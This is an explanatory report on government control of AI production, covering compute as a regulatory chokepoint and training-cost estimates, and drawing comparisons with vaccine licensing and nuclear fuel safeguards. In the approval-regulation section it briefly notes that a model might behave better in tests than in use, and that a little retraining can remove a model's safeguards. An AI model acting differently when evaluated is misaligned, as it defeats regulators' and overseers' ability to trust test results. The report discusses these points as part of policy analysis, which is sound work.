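# Government Control of AI Model Production and the Role of Computing Hardware

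## How an AI model is made and where a government could intervene

An AI model is a file of numbers that software uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Companies, universities and hobbyists make these models, and in most countries they can start without anyone's permission. By contrast, a producer needs a government's approval before selling a vaccine or starting a nuclear reactor. Whether a government could control AI production in a similar way depends partly on politics and law, but also a good deal on what developers need to make a model, who sells those things, and whether anyone could withhold them.

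Copying a finished model costs nothing, and training a small one costs little. But training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. People in the field call this computing power, and the chips that supply it, "compute".

### From the chip to the user

Production starts with processors built to do huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. The usual unit of comparison is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can do per second. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. At this stage a government could require a licence to sell or export a chip, keep a register of owners,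 or forbid sales to particular buyers.

Owners then install the chips in data centres. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its builder needs permits and a very large power connection, so the authorities usually hear about it early. They could send inspectors, or require the owner to report how much compute the site holds or check who its customers are. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that most AI development runs on rented chips. Customer checks matter because renting lets a company, including one abroad, train a model without possessing any chips.

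The next stage is training, which starts with a model whose weights (also called parameters) are random numbers. Software feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and has it predict the next token. The software then measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode a great deal about language and the world. Developers then refine the model with selected examples and with reward signals for good answers. At this stage, a government could require notice before a training run begins, require a licence for it, require safety tests partway through, or forbid runs above a certain size. Several laws already impose duties based on the amount of computing used in training.

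Training produces a file of weights, which is small compared with the machinery used to make it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can run, copy and alter the model. A government could set security standards for storing the weights, or test the model before anyone outside the company gets access.

A developer can release a model by keeping the weights on servers it controls and letting customers send requests over the network, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. A government could require approval before either kind of release, limit who gets access, or prohibit publication. It can also reverse a decision to allow a hosted model, because the operator still holds the weights and can switch the service off.

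The last stage is use. A single request needs far less compute than training, but popular services answer so many requests that most AI compute goes into running models, according to estimates that Sastry and colleagues collected. A government can forbid particular uses, require a hospital or a bank to check a model's output, or make someone liable for the harm the model does.

### What a rule can attach to, and when

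A government can regulate the producer, the product, an input or the use. It regulates the producer when it decides which companies may train large models and inspects how those companies work. It regulates the product when it requires each model to pass a test. Chip restrictions regulate an input, and a ban on using a model to impersonate voters regulates a use. Rules on producers and inputs are mostly production control, because they limit who may make a model, or how, before it reaches users. Rules on the product are mostly release control, because the government decides whether and to whom the maker may offer a finished model.

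A government must also choose when to intervene. A licence is permission that someone must obtain before acting. Under liability, people are free to act but must pay or face punishment if the result is bad. Most industries rely heavily on liability and on product standards, which have the advantage that nobody has to wait for an official's approval and the regulator doesn't have to predict which products will turn out to be dangerous.

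For ordinary harms, that may be enough for AI too. If a company's chatbot gives negligent medical advice, the patient can sue the company. Sastry and colleagues expect any regime to include rules on deployment, but they argue that these rules cannot handle the worst cases alone, for two reasons. First, the regulator may never find the deployment. A single copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, and whoever runs it might be a criminal group or foreign state that stole the weights and does not fear fines. Second, the harm can occur far from the model. If someone uses a model to design a pathogen, a regulator watching only hospitals, power grids and other sensitive settings would miss it, and suing for damages after an epidemic would do little good. For similar reasons, chemical weapons law already controls precursor chemicals as well as the weapons themselves.

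Critics cited by Sastry and colleagues worry that requiring a licence for large-scale training would keep out new competitors, concentrate power, and lead to regulatory capture, in which the biggest developers shape the rules in their own favour. These objections are strongest where the licence covers many small producers. A rule that covers only a dozen companies, each spending billions, keeps out few newcomers because few could afford to enter anyway, though it could still entrench those companies.

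### Why nobody can recall copied weights

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model the way a car maker recalls a faulty car, because each car is a single object with a registered owner, while the model is a file that any holder can copy. Once a thousand people have downloaded the file, at least a thousand complete and identical copies exist, and each can be copied again. Removing the file from the original website does not affect those copies. The developer cannot switch them off, because they run without any connection to it, and it has no list of later holders, because people can pass the file on without telling anyone.

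Safeguards are also hard to preserve. A developer may have trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train it a little further, and Sastry and colleagues point out that changes that take little computing power can make a model less safe. The developer can release a patched version, but it helps only the people who choose to install it.

After publication, a government can still order large hosting sites to take the file down and forbid companies within its reach to build on it. That would slow the spread and might limit commercial use, since serving a large model to thousands of people takes a data centre. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that even one copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, so not everyone could run the largest models. But a medium-sized firm or a criminal group could easily afford a few dozen chips, and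 a government has no practical way of finding them all. Theft has the same effect as publication, except that the developer may not notice. Controlling weights before release is therefore far more effective than trying to control them afterwards.

### How much compute a model takes

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the total for the main phase of training:

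training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, multiplying by the weight and adding the result to a running sum. Working backwards from the error to find how the weight should change takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any given token, and then only those active weights count. A model with one trillion active weights and about 17 trillion training tokens needs roughly 10^26 FLOP. One with 30 billion active weights and 5.6 trillion tokens needs about 10^24.

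Lawmakers have used 10^26 FLOP as a legal threshold. Epoch AI estimates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second at the number format common in training, but chips are idle much of the time until data arrives from memory or other chips. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of the peak, 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 69 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days, or 2,160 hours, a developer would need about 32,000 chips running day and night.

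Rental prices vary a lot. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a guide by Narahari on the site of a company that rents out chips, cited a market median near $3.39 an hour for on-demand rental. Electricity use can be estimated with the factors that Epoch AI applied to Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts. Multiplying by 2.03 accounts for switches and other equipment, multiplying again by 1.2 accounts for cooling and losses, and average draw is about three quarters of the peak.

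| | 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 690,000 |
| H100s needed for 90 days | 32,000 | 320 |
| Rent at $2.35 per chip-hour | $163 million | $1.6 million |
| Rent at $3.39 per chip-hour | $235 million | $2.4 million |
| Average power | 41 megawatts | 0.41 megawatts |
| Electricity over the run | 89 gigawatt-hours | 0.9 gigawatt-hours |

These figures could be off by a factor of two or three. Amazon's cloud service lists H100s at $5.97 an hour for prepaid blocks of time, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). At that price, the larger run would cost about $415 million. The chips' efficiency matters about as much as their rental price. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that Chinese developers get 15–35% of peak speed from the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections.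 At 25%, the larger run would need about 52,000 chips. Real training runs are of similar size. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

The gap between the two columns matters more than the exact prices. The larger run needs 41 megawatts, roughly the demand of 40,000 American homes, and a developer cannot draw that much power unnoticed. The smaller run needs forty servers of eight chips each and the power of about 400 homes. A university department with a good grant could afford to rent those servers, as could many thousands of companies.

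### What the largest runs cost

Grok 4 is the largest training run on public record. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. These estimates should have wide error bars because they rest on vague public statements from xAI and imply that each chip worked noticeably faster than in the example above. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

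The real maximum in late 2026 is probably higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year and their training costs grow 3.5-fold. If Grok 4 was on that trend, the biggest runs at the end of 2026, about a year and a half later, would cost a little over $3 billion. This figure is an extrapolation, not the cost of a particular model. Many useful models cost far less. In a correction that Willison reposted on a programming blog, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 took less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

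The final training run is also the smaller part of what a company spends on research compute. Denain and Wu compared companies' total spending on research compute with the cost of the runs that produced their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A company's total compute budget is larger still because it includes serving customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reported that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

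The first producer of a new kind of model needs much more hardware than its main training run suggests, which makes it easier for a government to detect. But later producers who already know which ideas work can skip many of the experiments, so the first producer's budget is a poor guide to what they must spend.

### The case for controlling chips

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, set out the best-known argument that governments could steer AI through its hardware. They argue that such controls are feasible, but they do not claim that every one would be wise, and they disagree about which ones would be. Of the inputs to a model (data, algorithms, skilled people and compute), they say only compute scores high on all four properties that make an input governable.

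A frontier cluster is *detectable* because it fills buildings the size of several football fields and needs its own cooling and power supply. Satellites can photograph it, and utilities have to serve it. An owner might still hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its computers are doing, so an inspector needs records from the operator to find out.

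Computing hardware is *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. While one person is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can. Smuggling and remote rental weaken this property in practice, but only by degrees, whereas an algorithm is available to everybody as soon as it is published.

Compute is *quantifiable*. Officials can count chips, look up their speed, and estimate what a cluster could train and how quickly. There is no comparable way to measure talent. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, observes that frontier developers have stopped reporting parameter counts, but outsiders can still estimate how much compute was used to train their models. However, the number of operations used in training only loosely predicts a model's ability. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters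 than Grok 4 but matches it on several benchmarks, largely because its training data was better chosen.

The fourth property is a *concentrated supply chain*, though the 2024 figures need updating. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%, which excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Across all AI chips, Nvidia has supplied over 60% of the world's computing capacity, according to a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index by United Nations University. Its rivals are growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips in volume.

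Far fewer companies make AI chips than design them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

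The supply chain for AI models has chokepoints, which are suppliers that producers cannot do without and that a government can identify and restrict. These suppliers are in several countries. The US government can give orders to Nvidia directly, but to restrict the rest of the chain it needs the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to cooperate, or some way to pressure them. Most other governments control no part of the chain and could act only on data centres in their own territory.

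All four properties also weaken as the number of chips shrinks. The AI Index put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. The 32,000 chips in the larger example are about one in 500 of that stock. The 320 in the smaller example are about one in 50,000, too few for a satellite or power company to pick out. A fixed compute threshold also becomes easier to reach over time. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP. The largest known data centre now, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could do that much arithmetic in about two days at the speed assumed above.

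This leaves two claims that only experience can test. The first is that governments can't control production, because if a few hundred rented chips and a couple of million dollars are enough to make a useful model, too many people in too many countries can make one for governments to enforce a licence. The second is that governments can control production at the frontier, because models there need so much compute that their producers are few, large and dependent on the same handful of suppliers. Both could be true for models of different sizes. They conflict when an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP appears in a model that took 10^24, because algorithms improved or someone trained a small model on a large one's outputs. They also conflict when a developer publishes the large model's weights, so that others can use it without training their own. A control at the frontier is very useful if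 abilities take ten years to spread in these ways, but if they take six months, it mostly determines who gets them first.

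## Vaccines: approval of the product and the factory

The United States has required vaccine makers to hold a licence for more than 120 years. In late 1901, thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus after doctors treated them for diphtheria with serum from an infected horse. Local establishments made such serum, and they had no common rules to follow. Congress passed the Biologics Control Act in 1902. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which now regulates vaccines, describes the first regulations in *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002). Makers needed a new licence every year, inspectors visited their plants, and the government could suspend or revoke a licence. Governments should be able to control vaccine production if they can control the production of anything, so vaccines are a good case for studying what such control depends on.

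### How a vaccine reaches the market

A company can start laboratory research on a vaccine without FDA permission. This stage often takes 10 to 15 years, according to *How Vaccines are Developed and Approved for Use*, a guide by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Before injecting the first volunteer, the company must file an application that includes its animal results and describes how it makes the vaccine. Vaillancourt explains in *Development and U.S. Regulation of Preventive Vaccines* that the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold.

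Human trials usually have three phases, which the agency describes in *Vaccine Development*. In phase 1, researchers test the vaccine on 20 to 100 volunteers and look mainly for bad reactions as the dose rises. In phase 2, they give different doses to hundreds of people and measure the immune response. In phase 3, thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a control, such as a placebo, and researchers count how many in each group fall ill.

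The FDA typically expects safety data on at least 3,000 vaccinated people, followed for at least six months. A side effect that occurs in one person in 1,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 3,000 (1 − 0.999^3,000), but one that occurs in one person in 100,000 has only about a 3% chance. The agency therefore keeps collecting reports of harm after approval and can order further studies.

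The company then applies for a biologics licence, which covers both the vaccine and the factory that makes it. The application can run to hundreds of thousands of pages, according to the FDA. Inspectors visit the factory while it is producing the vaccine, according to *Vaccine Product Approval Process*. The agency allows 12 months for a standard review and 8 for a priority one. In an emergency, it can authorise an unlicensed vaccine sooner.

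Even a licensed maker may not distribute a new batch, or "lot", until the FDA releases it. For each lot, the maker sends the agency its test results and, generally, samples, so that the agency can repeat the tests for purity, potency and sterility. The FDA continues to inspect the plant for as long as the company holds the licence.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that most of the cost of such a system comes from the required trials rather than the agency's decision. Few companies take on that cost. The CDC list of vaccines available in the United States has about 70 products from 13 companies, and Merck, Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline make about two thirds of them. Merck is the only supplier of chickenpox vaccine, and Sanofi is the only supplier of yellow fever vaccine.

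### The Cutter incident

Control was much looser in 1955. Jonas Salk had developed a polio vaccine from virus killed with formaldehyde, and a trial with 1.8 million children had found it safe and effective. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government licensed the vaccine within a day, under political pressure. Swedish researchers had already presented evidence that Salk's method did not reliably kill the virus. Regulators could not check every dose, so they relied on the makers' own tests.

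Some of the vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in California, contained live virus. About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine within ten days in April, and Dhawan and colleagues put the number of contaminated doses at about 120,000. At least 220,000 people, including household contacts, were exposed to the virus. It severely paralysed 164 of them and killed 10. Other counts differ, probably because they include different things. In a review of Paul Offit's book *The Cutter Incident*, Fitzpatrick (2006) gives 40,000 cases of polio and 200 children with some degree of paralysis.

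Cutter had followed the available guidelines, and its batches had passed the recommended tests. In *The Cutter Incident*, another review of Offit's book, Treanor (2006) lists several causes. The manufacturers did not fully understand the step that killed the virus, the tests were poor at finding remaining live virus, and one of the three strains was extremely virulent. A switch to glass filters at a critical step also looked trivial but had enormous consequences, and a regulator who had approved only the recipe would have missed it.

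Cutter's vaccine came off the market on 27 April. On 7 May, the Surgeon General recommended that all polio vaccination stop until inspectors had examined every plant and reviewed its safety tests. Production resumed with more precise tests and stricter standards for killing the virus, according to the FDA. The government turned the laboratory that oversaw vaccines into a separate division of the National Institutes of Health, and in 1972 moved it into the FDA.

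A jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still held it liable, because its vaccine had caused the disease it was supposed to prevent. In Treanor's summary, Offit argues that this precedent almost destroyed the American vaccine industry, and that only a later compensation programme kept manufacturers in business. Liability therefore came too late to protect the children, and it then threatened the supply of vaccines that worked.

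### Why companies obey

A vaccine maker would find it hard to work in secret, because it needs a specialised plant and volunteers for trials, whom it recruits through clinics that have their own regulators. It would also have trouble selling an unlicensed vaccine. Insurers and public programmes are the large buyers, and Carpenter and Ezell observe that an insurer will normally pay only for a listed product from a recognised provider. Doctors must meet professional standards and can be sued, so they have little reason to inject something unlicensed. Control is much weaker where buyers don't depend on doctors and insurers, as with nutritional supplements and home-grown cannabis.

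Companies also need the FDA's goodwill. New medicines earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable firm depends on future approvals.

Finally, the regulator and the company agree on what to measure. They can count cases of polio in two groups of children, and they know most of the ways a medicine can hurt someone. Without that agreement, the regulator would have no fair way to refuse a product.

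The FDA has less leverage over companies after approving their drugs. Within five years, companies had completed 26 of 85 follow-up studies that the agency required for drugs approved in 2008. This matters for AI because developers keep changing their models after release.

### Carpenter's doubts about an FDA for AI

In 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and critic of the AI industry, told the US Senate that AI needed a regime like the FDA's. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed that models be "safe before sale". Libertarian writers objected that lawsuits, self-regulation and existing duties of care could handle the harms. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, thought both sides were arguing over a loose metaphor. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024) set out what an FDA-style regime for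 AI would need. Carpenter revised the argument later that year with Carson Ezell.

Carpenter uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which the government requires a company to test a product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. A rule that only makes developers report their tests falls short of approval regulation because the regulator has no veto. The veto gives companies a reason to run the tests properly. Carpenter takes no position on whether approval regulation is good policy, even for drugs, and points out that it can exist alongside liability, so the libertarian alternatives do not rule it out.

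AI fits vaccine-style approval badly in some respects. Suppose an agency tests and approves a general-purpose model. A software company then trains it further on chemistry papers and sells the result as an assistant for laboratories. Does the assistant need a new approval?

**What is the product?** A drug regulator approves a particular molecule, which stays the same. The chemistry assistant's weights differ from the approved model's, but perhaps only slightly. Low-rank adaptation, a common way to modify a model, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a 10,000 by 10,000 grid of 100 million weights, the addition might be two 10,000 by 10 grids, which together hold 200,000 numbers. An addition of this size, 0.2% of the original, can still change what the model will do.

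If every such change counts as a new product, the agency will have so many to review that it will inspect each one badly, but if none counts, dangerous versions will escape review. Carpenter also points out that the FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same product, whereas regulators may learn little about the original model, or about another company's version, from an accident with the chemistry assistant.

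Vaccines also change after approval. In August 2026 the FDA approved a new formula of Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine as a supplement to the existing licence. ContagionLive (2026) reported that the decision rested on evidence from earlier versions. *2025 biological license application supplement noteworthy approvals* (2025) shows that the agency handled the previous year's formulas in the same way. The FDA can rely on earlier evidence because biologists have good reasons to expect the new formula to behave like the old one. There is less reason to expect this of a retrained model, since a little extra training can remove its safeguards. Testing every version before release, as the FDA does with batches, would help only partly, because a batch test checks that a new lot matches the approved vaccine, whereas the software company retrained the model to make it different.

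**What could go wrong?** Carpenter uses a simple model from insurance. If N harmful events happen in some period, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the costs of each, the total harm is

X = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N

In its simplest form, expected harm is the expected number of harmful events multiplied by their average severity. Researchers can estimate both for liver damage from a drug, but they may be unable to estimate either for a frontier model. Carpenter gives two possible reasons. One is what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. The other is "deep ambiguity", where they cannot list all the possible events.

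An agency could usefully test the chemistry assistant by asking it for help with known poisons, but a pass would be little evidence about kinds of harm the testers had not thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare such testing, known as red teaming, with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in tests than in use. As a partial remedy, Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology", in which people and AI systems work out in detail disasters that have not happened yet, much as armies run war games. Carpenter adds that a regulator should not impose the harshest rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

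This objection seems strongest for unfamiliar catastrophes. Regulators could refuse to approve a chemistry assistant that gives good instructions for making nerve gas, even if they did not know every other way it might do damage.

Most harmful drugs injure only the people who take them. Cutter's vaccine was an exception because vaccinated children infected their families, but doctors could recognize polio and the virus spread little beyond households. A model's risks can spread through copies of the model. Hardly anyone would want to steal a drug that failed its trials, but if the agency rejects the chemistry assistant, the weights still exist and a thief could run them. The company could also move to a country with looser rules and serve customers from there.

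Carpenter and Ezell conclude that approval at the point of sale may come too late for AI, so a government might have to require it for large training runs, for some kinds of retraining, or for the data centres that store the models. They also conclude that common minimum rules across countries matter far more for AI than for medicines, because a weak AI regulator can endanger everyone, whereas a weak drug regulator mostly endangers its own patients.

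### Conditions for a workable version

Carpenter leaves open the possibility that approval could work for AI. Carpenter considers the two greatest obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk, both of which could shrink.

Enforcement is easier with few producers, so it helps if frontier training stays expensive and hard to hide. This would make rules easier to enforce for the original model in the example, but not for the chemistry assistant, which a company could retrain without attracting notice.

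The agency could still regulate the assistant if the developer kept the weights and offered retraining as a service on its own servers. The licence could then require the developer to record each customer's changes, test each new version and switch off the bad ones, so the service would roughly take the place of the licensed plant. This arrangement fails once the weights are public. Hospitals, insurers and large firms might still refuse to use unapproved versions, as doctors refuse unlicensed vaccines, and Carpenter and Ezell think that institutions of this kind could develop around AI. These would keep most legitimate businesses to approved versions, but would not stop someone who wanted to use the model to make a weapon.

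The missing measures might resemble drug regulators' surrogate endpoints. The FDA often approves a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. Carpenter suggests that how easily testers can get past a model's safeguards might serve as a similar stand-in. The agency could rerun a standard set of attacks on the chemistry assistant after retraining, which would be quick and cheap. But it would need evidence that the score predicts real harm, and even in medicine experts dispute how well some surrogates predict patient outcomes.

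Both papers favour learning by stages. A government could begin with registration and incident reports, find out how often developers evade them, and add a veto later. American drug law grew this way. The 1906 Act let officials remove bad drugs from the market, a 1938 law required safety tests before sale, and a 1962 law required proof that a drug worked. Europe moved towards the stricter American standard, so different national rules did not produce a race to the bottom. Carpenter expects early AI rules to be easier to undo than drug rules, because fewer professions and companies have organised around them.

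The trouble with this approach is that the lessons in drug law came from people's deaths. Thirteen children died before the 1902 Act, and a poisonous solvent in a liquid medicine killed 107 people the year before the 1938 law. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI harms might be hard to recover from, and that such risks may call for strict rules from the start. An agency that set such rules would have to refuse models before it had good measures of what made them dangerous.

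## Nuclear power: licensed plants and inspected fuel

Carpenter and Ezell concluded that approval at the point of sale may come too late for AI. Governments control nuclear power earlier. A company needs a national licence before it starts to build a reactor, mostly to guard against accidents. In most countries, international inspectors also track the fuel to check that it isn't used to make bombs. People who propose treating AI chips like uranium usually have this tracking in mind.

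### The licence to build and run a reactor

The US government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954, when Congress let private companies develop nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating power plants in 1975, according to *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025). A company can apply for a construction permit and later for an operating licence, or for a combined licence that covers both. It has to show that the plant could withstand certain accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, without harming people or the environment, and that if one barrier against radiation fails, others will hold. NRC staff check the application, and members of the public can challenge it at a hearing. An operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the owner can apply to extend it.

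Engineers also estimate how likely the reactor core is to melt, how likely radiation is to escape the building, and how many people would then fall ill or die. Carpenter doubted that anyone could make such estimates for frontier AI. Nuclear engineers can make them because a plant consists of pumps, valves and pipes whose failure rates they can measure. Even so, the first big American study to make them, in 1975, overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the NRC moved away from it four years later.

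Developing a nuclear plant usually takes ten to twenty years, according to Guerra and Khlaaf. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two more reactors in 2008, got their licence in 2012, and finished the second reactor in 2024 at a total cost of more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Licensing took about four of those sixteen years. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million preparing one design for review. A company is unlikely to avoid the process, because it would have to build a power station in plain sight and find others willing to supply its fuel and buy its electricity.

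The United States is now loosening these rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite them within 18 months. In March 2026 the commission finished an optional licensing route for new designs. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that this route drops an explicit duty to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". The NRC replied that its general radiation standards were sufficient.

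National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026) explains that builders can rely on generic findings for 100 of 119 environmental issues, while 17 others still need a site-specific study. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that contested hearings, which often took years, now have limits of 6 to 18 months.

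The NRC says its safety standards have not changed, but it has fewer people to apply them. One of its commissioners says in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* that the people who left were the most experienced. Guerra and Khlaaf blame much of the loosening on AI companies, which want five to fifty gigawatts of extra power by 2028. If Guerra and Khlaaf are right, a rich industry that wants to build quickly can put a licensing system under heavy pressure even seventy years after its creation, and a licence for AI training would face that pressure from the start.

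### Why fissile material is a chokepoint

The principle of a simple atomic bomb has been public for decades. The hard part is getting the material, either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235.

Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. The two are chemically almost identical, so plants separate them by their slight difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Making ordinary reactor fuel, which is about 4% uranium-235, takes most of the separation needed to reach 90%, the usual weapons grade. To reach 4%, a plant must remove roughly 825 of the 993 heavier atoms. Removing another 163 brings the uranium to 60%, and removing only 4 more brings it to 90%. Real plants also lose some uranium-235 along the way.

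Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors produce it from uranium, but it is mixed into dangerously radioactive spent fuel, and extracting it requires a heavily shielded reprocessing plant. Anyone trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can therefore concentrate on enrichment and reprocessing.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see a hard line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology, because a country can run power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. This line seems a little too sharp, since France reprocesses spent fuel from civilian reactors, and centrifuges that enrich uranium to 4% can also enrich it to 90%. Still, an inspector can measure the difference. Klyman and Piliero are right that AI has no equivalent line, since a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent.

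### How inspectors look for missing material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which promise to work towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

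Inspectors use a unit called the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already prepared everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
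|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These quantities allow for losses in manufacturing, and a skilled state might need less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for the extra inspections.

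Inspection starts with bookkeeping. For each part of a plant, the operator reports what came in and what went out, and regularly measures the stock:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Plutonium accounts rarely balance exactly, because measurements are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes. Suppose a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with a standard error of 80 kg (1%), or ten significant quantities. If inspectors want to catch 95% of thefts while raising false alarms only 5% of the time, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 264 kg. Monthly accounts would help them notice a sudden loss, but someone who took a little each month could still hide the theft within the measurement error.

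Inspectors don't rely on accounting records alone, because a government might replace fuel rods with dummies, falsify shipping documents, or borrow material from another site for the day of the inspection. They also seal containers, leave cameras running, measure the radiation from stored fuel, study satellite images, and collect dust, which can contain traces of undeclared activities. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that, for highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

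The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had inspection agreements in force by mid-2025. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. It could conclude for only 75 states that all nuclear material, including any they might have hidden, was in peaceful use. The agency cannot stop a state that cheats. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes the agency's mission as deterring proliferation "through the risk of early detection".

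### What the controls have and have not prevented

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of these as nuclear-weapon states. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining. North Korea is the only country that promised under the treaty not to build a bomb and then openly built one.

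Inspections are only part of the reason so few countries built nuclear weapons. Kennedy's figure may have been too high. Some countries held back because the United States had promised to defend them, and others, such as South Korea and Taiwan, because it pressed them to stop. But scarce material made weapons programmes slow and visible, which gave other governments time to apply pressure.

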